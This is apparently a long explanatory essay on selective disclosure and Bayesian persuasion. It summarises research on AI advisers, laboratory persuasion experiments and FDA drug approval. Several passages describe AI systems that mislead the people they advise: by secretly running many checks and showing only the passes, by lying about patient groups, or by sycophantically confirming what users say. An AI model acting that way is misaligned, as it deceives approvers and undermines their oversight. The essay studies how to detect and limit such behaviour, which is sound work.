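|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 89% | 55% | 100% | 83% |
| 5 | 97% | 73% | 99% | 37% |
| 7 | 99% | 94% | 88% | 5% |

Requiring seven passes protects even a naive approver, who then only slightly overestimates the chance that the proposal is sound. But if the AI could secretly run thirty checks, it would find seven passes for 98 percent of unsound proposals.

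An approver can make up for some of this missing knowledge by testing how the AI behaves. The approver could give the AI 20 proposals already known to be unsound and count how many times it presents three passes. An AI that selects from ten checks will present three passes about 17 times, while one that reports three checks chosen in advance will do so about once. Even a small trial can therefore distinguish the two rules, if the AI behaves the same way in real cases.

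### When the algorithm is on the reader's side

Selection can also help a reader. In *Algorithmic Feature Highlighting for Human–AI Decision-Making*, Guo and Spiess (2026) study an algorithm that shares the reader's goals and picks a few facts from a file the reader has no time to read in full. The facts come straight from the file, so they are accurate even if a language model chooses them.

Guo and Spiess show that a rule that works perfectly for a sophisticated reader can badly mislead a naive one. In a version of their example, a file contains two numbers. The first is 0 or 1, the second is 0 or 9, and all four combinations are equally likely. The algorithm may show only one number, and it shows the first if their sum is odd and the second if it is even. A reader who knows this rule can always work out both numbers, because the choice of number reveals whether the sum is odd or even.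 A naive reader ignores that information and guesses the average for the missing number. The naive reader's average squared error is 10.25, compared with 0.25 if the algorithm always showed the second number.

Rules for sophisticated readers are also hard to compute. Guo and Spiess prove that finding the best one is NP-hard even when the algorithm can show only one fact, which means that no efficient general method is known. For naive readers, the algorithm can find the best choice efficiently by trying every combination of facts, as long as the number it may show is small and fixed. Guo and Spiess therefore recommend designing for naive readers.

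They tested this approach on survey data for 1,521 homes in the Minneapolis–St. Paul area. A simulated naive reader estimated each home's market value and its other features from the facts shown. The error score weighted the value and the other features equally, and showing no facts scored 1. Showing the same ten facts about every home reduced the error to 0.385 at best. Choosing ten facts separately for each home reduced it to 0.160, which was better than showing all 43 available facts (0.236). An algorithm that stopped adding facts when another would increase the error showed a median of 25 facts and reduced the error to 0.132.

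Selection could beat full disclosure because the algorithm had each home's market value, which the reader lacked. It scored each fact partly by how close it would bring the reader's estimate to that value. An algorithm built for the seller could use the same method to choose ten true facts that raise the estimate. Guo and Spiess assume throughout that the algorithm is not designed to do this, but acknowledge that a misaligned designer could deceive by leaving out the most relevant facts.

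Correcting for selection did not always help their simulated readers. With three chosen facts per home, sophisticated readers did better than naive ones on artificial data (an error of 0.229 against 0.271), but slightly worse on the real homes (0.264 against 0.249). Guo and Spiess attribute this mainly to their statistical model of housing, which fit the real homes poorly. A reader who corrects for selection using the wrong model can end up further from the truth than one who doesn't correct at all.

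### Many yes-or-no questions at once

A person may have to answer dozens of yes-or-no questions from one file, and an AI may favor yes on all of them. Yachbes and Tardos (2026), in *Quantifying Theoretical AI Alignment Guarantees*, model an AI that knows every answer and tries to get the person to say yes as often as possible. The person scores one point for each correct answer and knows the AI's rule for choosing what to reveal.

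When the questions are independent, an approval-seeking AI can treat each one like a separate defendant. Under the rule that is best for the AI, the person gets as many answers right as they would have with no advice, so asking about more things does not by itself make the AI more useful.

Linked questions can help the person, because evidence for a yes on one may reveal a no on another. Yachbes and Tardos prove that even then the person scores at most 3/2 times what they would score without advice. If the person gets one point for each correct answer and the AI gets one for each yes, their combined score is exactly one on a question whose true answer is no and at most two on a question whose true answer is yes. Their total is therefore limited, and each yes the AI secures leaves less of it for the person.

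The AI can always get a good share of that total. One way is to show the person two complete answer sheets, the true one and a decoy drawn at random from the prior, without saying which is which. The person then says yes wherever at least one sheet has a yes. Because the AI's best rule must do at least this well, Yachbes and Tardos can show that the person avoids at most half of the mistakes they would have made without advice. A person with no advice gets at least half of the answers right, so the ratio cannot exceed 3/2.

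The best example has six questions. Without advice the person expects 3.1 correct answers. With the AI's best rule the person expects 3.9, which is 39/31, or about 1.26, times as many. The AI gets five yeses on average. One of its messages leaves the last two answers at even odds, so the person says yes to both, but to get those two yeses the AI has to reveal the first four answers with certainty.

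Yachbes and Tardos assume that when several rules are equally good for the AI, it uses the one best for the person. The person's true gain could therefore be smaller. A person who misunderstands the rule could also do worse than with no advice.

### Advisers with different biases

A rival advocate can expose what a biased sender leaves out. Collina and colleagues show that AI advisers can have the same effect without being direct opponents, if some weighted average of their goals is close to the person's own. In their example, a doctor consults several medical AIs, each sponsored by a different drug company. Every AI prefers better treatment but also favors its sponsor's drugs. If all the relevant companies take part, these biases cancel out in the average.

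Under this condition, if a perfectly aligned adviser could teach the doctor the best choice, the doctor does as well in every equilibrium with the biased advisers as with the aligned one. If the doctor did worse, the weighted average of the biased advisers' payoffs would be lower than it could be, so at least one of them would gain by revealing everything, and the situation would not be an equilibrium.

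The condition fails when all the advisers want the same approval. If five AIs come from companies that each profit from a yes, the average of their preferences still favors yes. Two prosecutors are no better than one for the same reason. The theorem also assumes that the doctor knows how each AI behaves. In another version, the doctor tries every AI first and then uses only the best one, which encourages each adviser to be more useful than its rivals.

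To see whether such averages exist, Collina and colleagues produced 100 simulated advisers by rewording a single prompt and had them judge 1,000 ethical scenarios. A weighted average came substantially closer to the target judgments than any single adviser. Only the size of the improvement is informative, because the best average can put all its weight on the best adviser and so can never be worse. Rewording a prompt also produces scattered errors, whereas companies that sell similar products may share a bias. In real survey data, mixtures of several models' opinions also matched individual people's answers better than any one model did.

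### Giving an unknown AI less to work with

An approver who cannot tell whether an AI is helpful or hostile can limit the information the AI receives. Fudenberg and Liang (2025), in *Friend or Foe*, analyze this approach for a risky medical treatment that helps 40 of 100 patients. Treating a patient has a payoff of 1 if the patient benefits and −1 otherwise. The designer of the system gives the AI an attribute that divides the patients into groups of 40 and 60, and asks how likely patients in each group are to benefit. The designer can check the answer only against the known total of 40 patients who benefit.

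In the best case, the smaller group contains exactly the patients who benefit, and an honest AI reports this. The designer gains 40. But a hostile AI could report that nobody in the smaller group benefits and that two-thirds of the larger group does. The reported number of patients who benefit is still 40, so the designer doesn't notice the lie, treats 60 patients who do not benefit, and loses 60.

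This AI has no commitment and can lie, but the check on the total still limits it. The prior divided by the threshold is 0.4/0.5 = 0.8, so no report can get more than 80 patients treated. But because the report may be false, the limit on approvals no longer ensures that the designer does at least as well as without advice.

Giving the AI a less revealing attribute reduces the damage it can do. Suppose 30 of 100 patients benefit and the designer will risk at most 10 mistaken treatments. The designer should give the AI an attribute that singles out only 10 patients. The AI cannot get the other 90 treated, whatever it reports, because at least 45 of them would have to benefit and the designer knows that only 30 patients do. The AI can therefore help or harm at most 10 patients.

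How much the designer should reveal depends on how likely the AI is to be hostile. In the example with 40 patients, if the designer weights the worst case by that probability, full access to the 40/60 attribute is best when the probability is below 1/3. The designer should single out just under 20 patients when it is between 1/3 and 1/2, and reveal nothing when it is above 1/2. When fewer than a third of patients benefit, there is no middle range, and the designer should switch from full access to none at 1/2. These cutoffs come from comparing the most helpful outcome with the most harmful one, and most real systems presumably fall somewhere between.

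Fudenberg and Liang contrast their approach with a model by Chen and co-authors, who would test the AI without letting it know which tasks are tests. If there are enough tests and the AI's memory is imperfect, a misaligned system either reveals itself or behaves well to avoid detection. Hiding which tasks are tests would also make the trial with 20 unsound proposals more reliable.

### Experts who want to look competent

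An approver may reject even good advice if they have something to lose by taking it. In *Attribution and Persuasion*, Li, Li and colleagues (2024) distinguish two reasons why an AI and an expert might disagree. The AI may have detected a fact that the expert missed, such as an anomaly on an X-ray, or it may interpret the same facts differently. In their model, the AI always persuades the expert when it points out a missed fact, but when it offers a different interpretation, it persuades only experts who doubt their own judgment enough.

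When an AI interprets the facts differently from an expert, a highly skilled expert is right to hold firm. A less skilled expert should give way, but one who cares about their reputation imitates the skilled expert to avoid looking weak, and so rejects good advice.

Li and colleagues find that hiding the AI's reasons can solve this problem. An expert who sees only the recommendation cannot rule out having missed a fact, so under the paper's assumptions even the skilled expert follows it. Less skilled experts can then follow it too without revealing their skill level. Hiding the reasons makes decisions more accurate overall if enough experts are less skilled.

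This result holds only under narrow conditions. If experts care only about accuracy and cannot gather more evidence, hiding the AI's reasons can only make their decisions worse, because the AI may have seen a decisive fact even when its recommendation agrees with the expert's. If gathering evidence takes effort, hiding the reasons can sometimes improve accuracy by giving experts more cause to look for themselves. Hiding them makes the AI less persuasive if observers tend to see things that are not there rather than miss things that are. The model also assumes that the AI honestly recommends what its information supports. When an AI instead favors approval, hiding its reasons removes the evidence an approver would need to detect that the AI had been selective. Letting experts consult the AI privately avoids this problem, and Li and colleagues find that it too can improve accuracy.

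### Influence by other means

In an online discussion about using Bayesian persuasion to model persuasive AI, one participant objected that an AI might get a judge to do something other than Bayesian updating. Flattery, pressure or repetition could change a decision without adding evidence. This is a limit of the theory, which assumes that the judge updates correctly.

But an AI does not need such methods to mislead someone. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (2026) models a chatbot that always reports whatever most increases the user's confidence in what the user has just said, whether or not it is true. The user applies Bayes' rule perfectly but, believing the chatbot is impartial, can become steadily more certain of something false. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) similarly concludes that when an AI generates examples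 to fit the user's hypothesis, a user who treats them as independent evidence grows more confident without getting closer to the truth.

The ten checks suggest a way to tell these explanations apart. Over many proposals, a sophisticated approver's beliefs average 50 percent, the same as the prior, while a naive approver's average more than 80 percent. An average above the prior therefore shows that something is wrong, but approvers' beliefs after seeing three passes help identify the cause. If they report about 89 percent, ignoring selection is enough to explain it. If they report 97 percent, or if rewording the same three passes changes their answers, something other than the evidence is influencing them.

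Another participant pointed out that people choose an AI's reward and could penalize it for withholding information. This works only if whoever sets the reward can detect the withholding and wants the approver to decide well. A company that sells the product under review may be able to detect withholding but has little reason to penalize it.

Approvers can limit the influence of wording by asking for results in a standard form, with no argument attached. This does not reduce the influence of selection, since a plain table with three passes still leads a naive approver to a belief of 89 percent.

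## What laboratory experiments with people found

A naive approver becomes too confident when a sender shows only the best of many results. To test how people handle such evidence, economists pay participants, usually students, to play sender and approver in games with colored balls or cards. In most of these games, a guess of "red" stands for approval. The sender earns money whenever the approver guesses red, and the approver earns money for guessing correctly.

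### When the approver can see the test

The simplest experiments follow the theory closely and show the approver exactly how the sender's test works. Nguyen (2017), in *Bayesian Persuasion: Evidence from the Laboratory*, gave each sender two red cards and three blue ones to put into red or blue envelopes. A computer picked one of the five envelopes. The approver saw its color and how the sender had filled all five, then guessed the color of the card inside.

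The prior is 0.4 and the threshold is 0.5, so in theory a sender can get a guess of red 80 percent of the time by putting both red cards and two blue ones into red envelopes. But a red envelope is then equally likely to hold either color, so the approver is indifferent and might guess either way. Putting only one blue card in with the red ones raises the probability of a red card to 2/3 and gets a guess of red 60 percent of the time. Nguyen treats this safer plan as the best one because it succeeds more often unless indifferent approvers guess red at least three-quarters of the time.

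In early sessions, senders had six strategies and 16 paid rounds, and they chose more or less at random. Nguyen then cut the choice to four strategies, ran 80 paid rounds with 84 participants, and showed senders what each strategy had earned on average. By the end, about 70 percent of senders chose the best strategy. Approvers guessed as the theory predicts in 91 percent of rounds. Their task was fairly easy because they could count the red and blue cards in envelopes of the selected color.

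Wu and Ye made approvers work out the probabilities themselves. Their subjects were 92 students at the University of Arizona, and they used a box with 3 red balls and 7 blue ones, the same proportions as in the prosecutor example. The sender chose a perfect detector, no detector, or an imperfect one that catches every red ball but also reports "red" for 20 percent of blue balls. The approver saw which detector the sender had chosen, its error rates, and then its signal. Senders chose the imperfect detector 66 percent of the time. When it reports "red", the ball is red with probability 0.68, and approvers who got that signal guessed red 86 percent of the time.

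These approvers guessed correctly in 86 percent of rounds, compared with the 70 percent they could expect from always guessing blue. They gained from the evidence because Wu and Ye did not offer senders the 3/7 test.

### Changing how far senders can bind themselves

*Rules and Commitment in Communication* (Fréchette, Lizzeri and Perego, 2021) uses one game that includes cheap talk, disclosure and Bayesian persuasion as special cases. The subjects were 384 undergraduates at New York University. In the game, a computer draws a ball from an urn that holds one red ball and two blue ones. The approver earns $2 for guessing the ball's color correctly, and the sender earns $2 if the approver guesses red. The prior probability of red is therefore 1/3, the approval threshold is 1/2, and the predicted approval rate under full commitment is 2/3.

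The sender first sets sliders for how often to send each message if the ball is red and if it is blue, and the approver sees this plan. The sender then learns the ball's color and can secretly revise the plan for that color. The computer draws the message from the announced plan with a fixed probability (20, 80 or 100 percent) and from the revision otherwise. Fréchette and colleagues call this probability the degree of commitment. The experimenters read the instructions aloud, telling everyone the probability and explaining that the approver would never see the revision.

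The experiment also varied whether the sender could lie. With unverifiable messages, the sender may say "red", "blue" or nothing, whatever the color. With verifiable messages, the sender may only name the true color or say nothing. Zero commitment would give cheap talk under the first rule and the disclosure game under the second, while full commitment gives Bayesian persuasion under both. The treatments with 20 percent commitment stand in for zero commitment because the predicted outcome is the same.

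With more commitment, the approver should learn more when the sender can lie, because the sender becomes more believable, but less when the sender cannot lie, because the sender can then avoid unraveling. With full commitment, the best plan for a sender who cannot lie is to stay silent about every red ball and half of the blue ones, which makes silence persuasive.

To measure how much information senders gave, Fréchette and colleagues calculated the correlation between the ball's color and the guesses a perfectly rational approver would make. A correlation of 0 means the messages are useless to the approver, and 1 means they reveal the color.

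| Commitment | Verifiable, predicted | Verifiable, observed | Unverifiable, predicted | Unverifiable, observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 80% | 0.57 | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.32 |
| 100% | 0.50 | 0.77 | 0.50 | 0.34 |

Both effects went in the predicted direction. This is fairly strong support for the theory, because a general tendency toward honesty or confusion would not produce opposite effects. But the sizes did not match the predictions. With verifiable messages, full commitment reduced the information by only about a quarter of the predicted amount. And at full commitment, where the theory predicts that the rule about lying makes no difference, senders gave far more information when they could not lie.

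The same senders also behaved differently before and after they learned the ball's color. With 80 percent commitment and unverifiable messages, their announced plans scored 0.43 and their secret revisions 0.02, because most senders who saw a blue ball switched to saying "red". With verifiable messages, the announced plans scored 0.83 and the revisions 0.99, because senders who saw a red ball wanted to prove it was red.

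Approvers understood that a plan means little if the sender can probably change it. With full commitment and unverifiable messages, those who got the message "red" guessed red 40 percentage points more often when the announced plan made red the more likely color than when it did not. With 20 percent commitment, the difference was 6 points. In a 2022 supplement to the article, Fréchette and colleagues report that when senders announced a nearly truthful plan, approvers guessed correctly 88 percent of the time if the plan was binding and 67 percent if commitment was 20 percent, which is no better than always guessing blue.

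Approvers were still far from perfect. In a simpler version with 70 participants, only two messages and full commitment, they guessed red 57 percent of the time when red was at least as likely as blue, and 11 percent when it was less likely. The message's label also affected their guesses, though in theory it should not have. When the evidence favored red, they guessed red 62 percent of the time if the message was "red" but 38 percent if it was "blue".

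Most approvers in this simpler version behaved as if they had a threshold. For nearly nine in ten, a single personal threshold accounts for more than 80 percent of each one's guesses. But only a quarter had thresholds within 5 percentage points of the right one, and the rest were too strict or too lenient. Wu and Ye mention another possible reason for rejecting weak evidence, from an experiment by Au and Li, who suggest that approvers punish a sender for revealing too little by disregarding the sender's advice.

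A sender facing such varied approvers does best with stronger evidence than the theory recommends, as the earlier analysis of secret thresholds implies. In the main treatment with full commitment and unverifiable messages, Fréchette and colleagues estimate that the most profitable plan would have scored 0.60, with a false positive rate of about 37 percent, compared with 0.50 and 50 percent for the theory's plan.

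### Senders who ignore their own commitment

Actual plans scored only 0.34 in that treatment, well below both figures, and approvers' mistakes do not explain why. Fréchette and colleagues attribute the low score mainly to what they call commitment blindness. A commitment-blind sender announces the plan that would be best if no commitment were possible, and so gains nothing from being able to commit.

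With unverifiable messages, this mistake means planning to say "red" whatever the color, which reveals too little because the approver sees the plan and learns nothing from the message. With verifiable messages, where senders cannot lie, it means planning to show every red ball and say nothing about blue ones, which reveals too much because the approver can always tell the color.

Senders in the 80 percent treatments made choices both with and without commitment, and a clustering algorithm grouped similar strategies. With unverifiable messages, 30 percent of strategies fit commitment blindness and 46 percent were close to the theoretical optimum. With verifiable messages, the shares were 33 and 23 percent. Most senders kept to one type of strategy from round to round. A statistical model that includes these types and allows for random mistakes reproduces 70 to 80 percent of the gap between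 verifiable and unverifiable messages at full commitment.

A dislike of lying cannot explain the gap, because it would make senders more informative when they can lie. But the experiment does not show why some senders are commitment-blind. They may misunderstand commitment, expect approvers to ignore the plan, or find it harder to plan for both colors than to reply to one.

Based on this finding, a ban on forged evidence seems more valuable to an approver than it is in theory, but I would be wary of relying on this.

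The extra information comes from a mistake by senders that practice may correct. Nguyen's senders took up to 80 rounds to find the best strategy, while senders in the experiment by Fréchette and colleagues played 25 rounds.

### Stricter approvers and rival senders

Laboratory experiments have tested two of the remedies analyzed earlier, a higher threshold and a rival sender. In a further treatment with 72 participants, Fréchette and colleagues cut the approver's reward for correctly guessing red from $2 to 67 cents. This raises the threshold from 1/2 to 3/4 and lowers the sender's best false positive rate from 1/2 to 1/6. Senders had full commitment and could lie, and approvers again saw the plan.

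Senders provided better evidence when the approver's threshold rose, but the improvement was smaller than theory predicts. Fréchette and colleagues found that the difference between the average posterior for red balls and the average for blue balls rose from 0.30 to 0.42, while the theory predicts a rise from 0.25 to 0.63. Many senders adapted, but a sizable minority kept using plans that would have suited the old threshold and could not persuade a rational approver at the new one. A stricter approver can therefore expect better evidence from some senders and useless evidence from others, at least at first.

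Wu and Ye tested rivalry with another 105 students. A second sender, who earned money from a guess of "blue", saw the first sender's detector and signal and then chose a detector too. The approver saw both detectors and both signals. In theory, the first sender should respond to this rivalry by choosing the perfect detector every time.

With two senders, approvers guessed correctly 93 percent of the time, up from 86 percent with one. First senders chose the perfect detector 39 percent of the time in the last ten rounds, compared with 26 percent without a rival, but the increase was not statistically significant. Wu and Ye attribute 73 percent of the gain in information to the second sender's own evidence. First senders had little reason to choose the perfect detector, because they earned about the same with the imperfect one. This was because their rivals sometimes failed to respond to an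 imperfect "red" signal, and approvers who saw two conflicting imperfect signals guessed red about a quarter of the time, although blue had a probability of 0.7.

### Do approvers allow for evidence they do not see?

*The Selective Disclosure of Evidence* (Farina, Fréchette and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct evidence on selection, from an experiment with 414 students at Columbia and New York University. An urn is equally likely to be red or yellow. In the red urn, 45 percent of balls carry the letter A and 10 percent carry D. These figures are reversed in the yellow urn, and the shares of B and C lie in between. The sender sees the urn's color and draws 1, 3, 10 or 50 balls. The sender can then show the approver up to one ball, or up to three, but cannot misreport a letter.

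The approver states a probability that the urn is red instead of accepting or rejecting, and the sender earns more when that probability is higher. Everyone knows the contents of both urns, how many balls the sender drew and how many the sender may show, so the approver only has to work out how the sender chose which balls to show.

If the sender draws one ball and shows an A, the urn is red with probability 0.82. If the sender draws 50 balls and always shows the best one, an A is almost no evidence about the urn, because nearly every sender will have one. Approvers' average estimate of the probability of red fell from 0.82 with one ball to 0.64 with 50. Farina and colleagues' estimates imply that the correct probability with 50 balls was about 0.55, given how these senders behaved. An approver with a threshold of 0.6 and the average belief would therefore accept when they should reject.

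Approvers corrected for selection by 64 to 80 percent as much as they should have, depending on the treatment. The table shows how much too high their stated probabilities were on average.

| What the approver saw | Average overestimate, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| The only ball drawn | 5.0 |
| All three balls drawn | −3.3 (not significant) |
| Nothing, when the sender had drawn one ball | 9.9 |
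| Nothing, when the sender had drawn three balls | 14.6 |
| One ball chosen from 10 | 11.6 |
| One ball chosen from 50 | 10.1 |
| Three balls chosen from 10 | 4.7 (not significant) |
| Three balls chosen from 50 | 11.3 |

Approvers misread silence and selected evidence to a similar degree, but selection did more harm overall because it was much more common than silence. Senders with 10 or 50 balls nearly always showed as many as they could, so a rule against silence would have changed little. Farina and colleagues show that a fixed mix of naive and sophisticated approvers can account for both kinds of error.

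Asking for more evidence helped only when the sender had a limited supply. When the sender drew 10 balls, raising the maximum shown from one to three increased the correlation between the urn's color and approvers' answers from 0.26 to 0.62. When the sender drew 50, the correlation fell from 0.23 to 0.15, but the change was not statistically significant.

In the treatments for which Farina and colleagues give figures, between 9 and 18 percent of senders also avoided misleading approvers. They showed their best balls when the urn was red but not when it was yellow, and earned less as a result. This made the evidence more informative than the theory predicts. If a sender had no such scruples, an approver would have less reason to trust a favorable ball, and the overestimates could be larger.

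In the experiment by Degan, Li and Xie (2023), *An experimental investigation of persuasion through selective disclosure of evidence*, a persuader provides evidence about a project and a decision-maker chooses whether to approve it. The experiment varies whether the persuader has private information and whether they are a person or a robot. Cotton (2017), discussing *Persuasion Bias in Science*, an early version of the study, describes a researcher who draws one piece of evidence and either reports it or draws a second and reports that instead. The evaluator sees the report and should allow for the possibility that it replaced a worse result.

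In the 2019 version of the paper, Degan and colleagues find that researchers behaved as the theory predicts, but evaluators departed from it significantly. Researchers always gained from being able to select, although the theory predicts that this ability sometimes hurts them.

Letting approvers choose what to check may not raise their earnings. Burdea, Montero and Sefton (2018), in *Communication with Partially Verifiable Information*, had senders make a claim with two parts, only one of which could be verified. Approvers were more likely to see the sender's best evidence when the sender chose which part to verify, but they earned about the same whichever of them chose.

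### Small stakes, abstract tasks and student participants

The percentages above are poor estimates of how often professionals go wrong. A typical session paid $17 to $37 for one to two hours, and a wrong guess cost the approver a dollar or two at most. A regulator or judge has more at stake, more time and often expert staff, all of which might reduce errors. The experiments also used balls and urns, so participants couldn't draw on the background knowledge that could make an experienced approver suspicious of a result.

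Comparisons between treatments are more informative because the participants and stakes are similar and only the rules differ. If students become more skeptical when the sender has more balls to choose from, but not skeptical enough, professionals could plausibly make the same mistake, though perhaps to a different degree. Farina and colleagues got similar results from a second design with different states, signals and payments. They also cite field studies of nutrition labels and restaurant hygiene grades in which businesses withheld more information than the unraveling argument predicts.

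In some ways the approver's task is easier in the laboratory. After every round, Farina and colleagues showed approvers the urn's true color and all the balls the sender had drawn, and they measured errors only in the last 15 of 30 rounds. Few approvers elsewhere get such feedback. The researchers also told approvers how many balls the sender had drawn, whereas an approver reading a company's application often has to guess how many tests the company ran.

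## What the record of drug approval shows

In drug approval, the sender is the company that developed the drug, and the approver is a regulator such as the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). The state is whether the drug's benefits outweigh its risks. The company designs and pays for the trials, and it profits from approval whether or not the drug works.

The FDA has more power than the judge in the earlier examples. It can comment on a trial's design before the trial starts, demand more research, inspect the records and refuse approval. US law requires companies to register most trials beyond the first phase on the public website ClinicalTrials.gov within 21 days of enrolling the first patient. They must post the results within a year of the trial's main completion date, but can get an extension while a drug awaits approval. An application to the FDA must include all the relevant trial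 data the company has, favorable or not.

These rules limit hiding and forgery, but they leave the company much choice over what to test. FDA's *Demonstrating Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness for Human Drug and Biological Products* (2026), a draft guidance for companies, explains how much that choice matters. For example, a company may try to show only that its drug is not much worse than an existing one. The draft warns that success in such a trial could mean that both drugs worked or that neither did. A company may also measure a surrogate endpoint, such as a blood count, which predicts how patients will fare without measuring it directly.

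A regulator can respond by setting some of the tests itself. *Bayesian Persuasion in Sequential Trials* (Su, Subramanian and Schoenebeck, 2021) models a sender who designs an early phase of testing, followed by a phase that someone else has designed. Suppose 30 of 100 drugs work, the regulator's threshold is 0.5, and a mandatory trial passes 80 percent of working drugs and 20 percent of useless ones. With no other evidence, the regulator approves the 38 drugs that pass and decides correctly on 80 of the 100.

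If the company can first run any early test it likes, its best choice is one that sorts the drugs into about 17 with a 0.8 probability of working and 83 with a 0.2 probability. The regulator approves the whole first group, because even a failed mandatory trial leaves those drugs at 0.5. It also approves the drugs in the second group that pass the mandatory trial. Approvals rise to 43, but the regulator is still right 80 times. The mandatory trial adds 10 correct decisions to what the company's best test alone would give, and the company's evidence adds none. Su and colleagues also show that if early results can send a drug to a later phase with no informative test, the company does as well as if no trial were mandatory.

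### Testing until the evidence suffices

Suppose a company publishes every result as it arrives and can stop testing whenever it likes, including right after a lucky streak. If the regulator applies Bayes' rule to all the data, the company still cannot get more than the full-commitment approval rate, which is the prior divided by the threshold.

On average, the regulator's belief after the next result will equal its belief now. The company can stop on good news, but it cannot know beforehand that the next result will be good. By the optional stopping theorem, the regulator's average belief when testing ends therefore equals the prior under any stopping rule. The limit on approvals then follows as it did for the prosecutor's single test.

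A small example shows how the company reaches this limit. Of 100 drugs, 20 work, and the threshold is 0.5. Each study succeeds with probability 2/3 if the drug works and 1/3 if it does not, so a success doubles the odds that the drug works and a failure halves them. The odds start at 1 to 4, and the company needs two more successes than failures to make them even. If it can continue indefinitely, every working drug eventually reaches even odds. A useless drug does so with probability 1/4, so 20 of the 80 useless drugs also reach them. The regulator approves 40 of the 100 drugs, or 0.2/0.5, and half of those approved are useless.

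By publicly repeating its one crude test, this company does as well as if it could design any test. Ni, Shen and Tang (2023) work out in *Sequential Persuasion Using Limited Experiments* when a sequence of restricted experiments can achieve this in general.

A regulator who relies on a conventional significance test has less protection. The test measures how often a useless drug would produce results at least as good as those observed, and the usual one-sided limit is 2.5 percent. That limit holds for a single analysis at a planned time. If the company analyzes the data at five equally spaced points and stops at the first significant result, a useless drug succeeds about 7 percent of the time. With ten analyses the figure is about 10 percent, and with no limit on the number of analyses, a useless drug is certain to succeed eventually. This is one reason the FDA advises companies to specify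 the main analysis in advance and keep interim results confidential.

### Who decides when to stop

Research costs money and takes time, so a company may abandon a drug before the evidence is clear. In *Research and the Approval Process*, Henry and Ottaviani (2019) study how this decision depends on who controls the process. In their model, the company pays for the research, and results arrive continuously and in public. Henry and Ottaviani compare three arrangements and match them to periods in the history of US drug regulation.

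In the early twentieth century, companies decided when to take a drug to market, and doctors and patients decided whether to use it. In the model, the company stops research as soon as belief in the drug reaches the approver's threshold, then makes a single request for approval. Its approval rate approaches the full-commitment rate as the costs of research and delay shrink to zero, even though it has made no commitment.

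Congress strengthened the FDA in 1938, after a medicine containing a toxic solvent killed more than 100 people, and the agency gradually gained the power to demand more data. A regulator with this power does not approve a drug that only just meets its threshold. Approval at that point has no expected benefit, so the regulator loses nothing by waiting and may learn something useful. Companies respond to the higher demands by giving up sooner on drugs with poor early results.

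After the thalidomide disaster, the 1962 amendments let the FDA set standards before research begins. Henry and Ottaviani find that a regulator who can commit to a standard in advance should choose one above its own threshold but below the one it would insist on case by case. The lower standard encourages companies to keep testing drugs that start badly, which leaves both sides better off than when the regulator cannot commit. Henry and Ottaviani also mention a more flexible policy that keeps the standard high while results are good and lowers it after bad news so that the company does not give up.

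If research were free and instant, a committed regulator would learn the truth about every drug, while a company in control would win approval for too many harmful ones. With realistic research costs, Henry and Ottaviani find that company control is often better for society, because the company abandons fewer good drugs and brings them to market sooner. Their measure of social benefit includes the company's profits. If only the approver's interests count, company control is the worst of the three arrangements and a committed regulator is the best.

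### Many trials, with the best submitted

A company that can hide results can win approval much more easily. At a one-sided 2.5 percent level, ten trials of a useless drug produce at least one success 22 percent of the time and at least two successes 2.5 percent of the time. If the company runs only two trials, both succeed 0.06 percent of the time.

The table applies these rates to 1,000 candidate drugs, of which 100 work. A trial of a working drug succeeds 90 percent of the time, and the regulator approves whenever it sees the required number of successes.

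| What the company does | Working drugs approved | Useless drugs approved | Share of approvals that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs one trial | 90 | 23 | 20% |
| Runs two trials, and both must succeed | 81 | 1 | 1% |
| Runs ten trials and shows one success | 100 | 201 | 67% |
| Runs ten trials and shows two successes | 100 | 22 | 18% |

If a company hides eight trials, a two-trial requirement protects patients about as well as a one-trial requirement would if the company hid none. The theory of secret tests implies that a regulator that suspected hidden trials could demand a stricter test, but it would need a good estimate of how many trials companies hide.

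### Setting the standard by costs and profits

Trials are expensive, which discourages companies from testing useless drugs in the hope of a lucky result. Aleksey Tetenov's *An Economic Theory of Statistical Testing* (2016) derives a significance level from this deterrent. In the model, the company knows more about its drug than the regulator does, and the regulator commits to a test. A company with a useless drug loses money on average if its chance of passing is below the cost of the trial divided by the profit from approval. The regulator can keep such companies from applying by setting the significance level at that ratio. Tetenov estimates that the ratio is about 15 percent for an average late-stage drug trial, which would make the test far more lenient than one at the 2.5 percent level.

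Drugs vary widely around the average. In Prasad and Makary (2026), *One Pivotal Trial, the New Default Option for FDA Approval*, two senior FDA officials cite a cost of $30 million to $150 million for a pivotal trial, the kind of large trial that supports an approval. A useless drug has a 1 in 40 chance of passing at the 2.5 percent level, so testing it is profitable on average if approval would bring a profit of more than 40 times the trial's cost. That threshold is $1.2 billion to $6 billion, depending on the trial.

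If the company must instead succeed in two trials in a row, and pays for the second only if the first succeeds, the profit has to exceed 1,640 times the cost of one trial, which is at least $49 billion. Hiding failures would remove most of the second trial's deterrent effect, because a company that could continue until it had two successes would need a profit of more than 80 times the cost of one trial, or $2.4 billion for the cheapest trials.

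Bates, Jordan and colleagues extend the idea in *Principal-Agent Hypothesis Testing* (2022) to a regulator who can vary the reward with the strength of the evidence, for example by limiting how much of a weakly supported drug the company may sell. They prove that testing a useless drug is never worthwhile if the average reward for such a drug is at most the cost of the trial. Statisticians call the reward divided by the trial's cost an e-value when it meets this condition.

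*Incentive-Theoretic Bayesian Inference for Collaborative Science* (2023) shows that a company's willingness to pay for a trial reveals information about its prior. Suppose a trial costs $100 million and approval is worth $1 billion. A company that cares only about expected profit will run the trial only if it sees at least a 10 percent chance of approval. The chance that the drug is useless and passes anyway is at most 2.5 percent. So if the company judges its own drugs accurately, at most a quarter of those approved are useless. Bates and colleagues recommend setting the significance level strictly below the ratio of cost to profit. A regulator following this advice would need stricter tests for potential blockbusters than for drugs with small markets, and would have to estimate a drug's profits before it has any sales.

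### Published results against filed results

Because companies file their trials with the FDA, researchers can compare what the regulator saw with what doctors could read. Turner and colleagues did this for 12 antidepressants in *Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy* (2008). They found 74 trials with 12,564 patients in FDA reviews, then searched medical journals for each one.

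The FDA judged 38 of the trials positive, and companies or researchers published 37 of those. Of the other 36, which the FDA considered negative or questionable, 22 were never published, 11 were published in a way that made the result look positive, and only 3 were published as negative. In the journals, 94 percent of the trials looked positive, while the FDA judged 51 percent positive. The published effect of the drugs was also 32 percent larger on average than the effect in the FDA's data.

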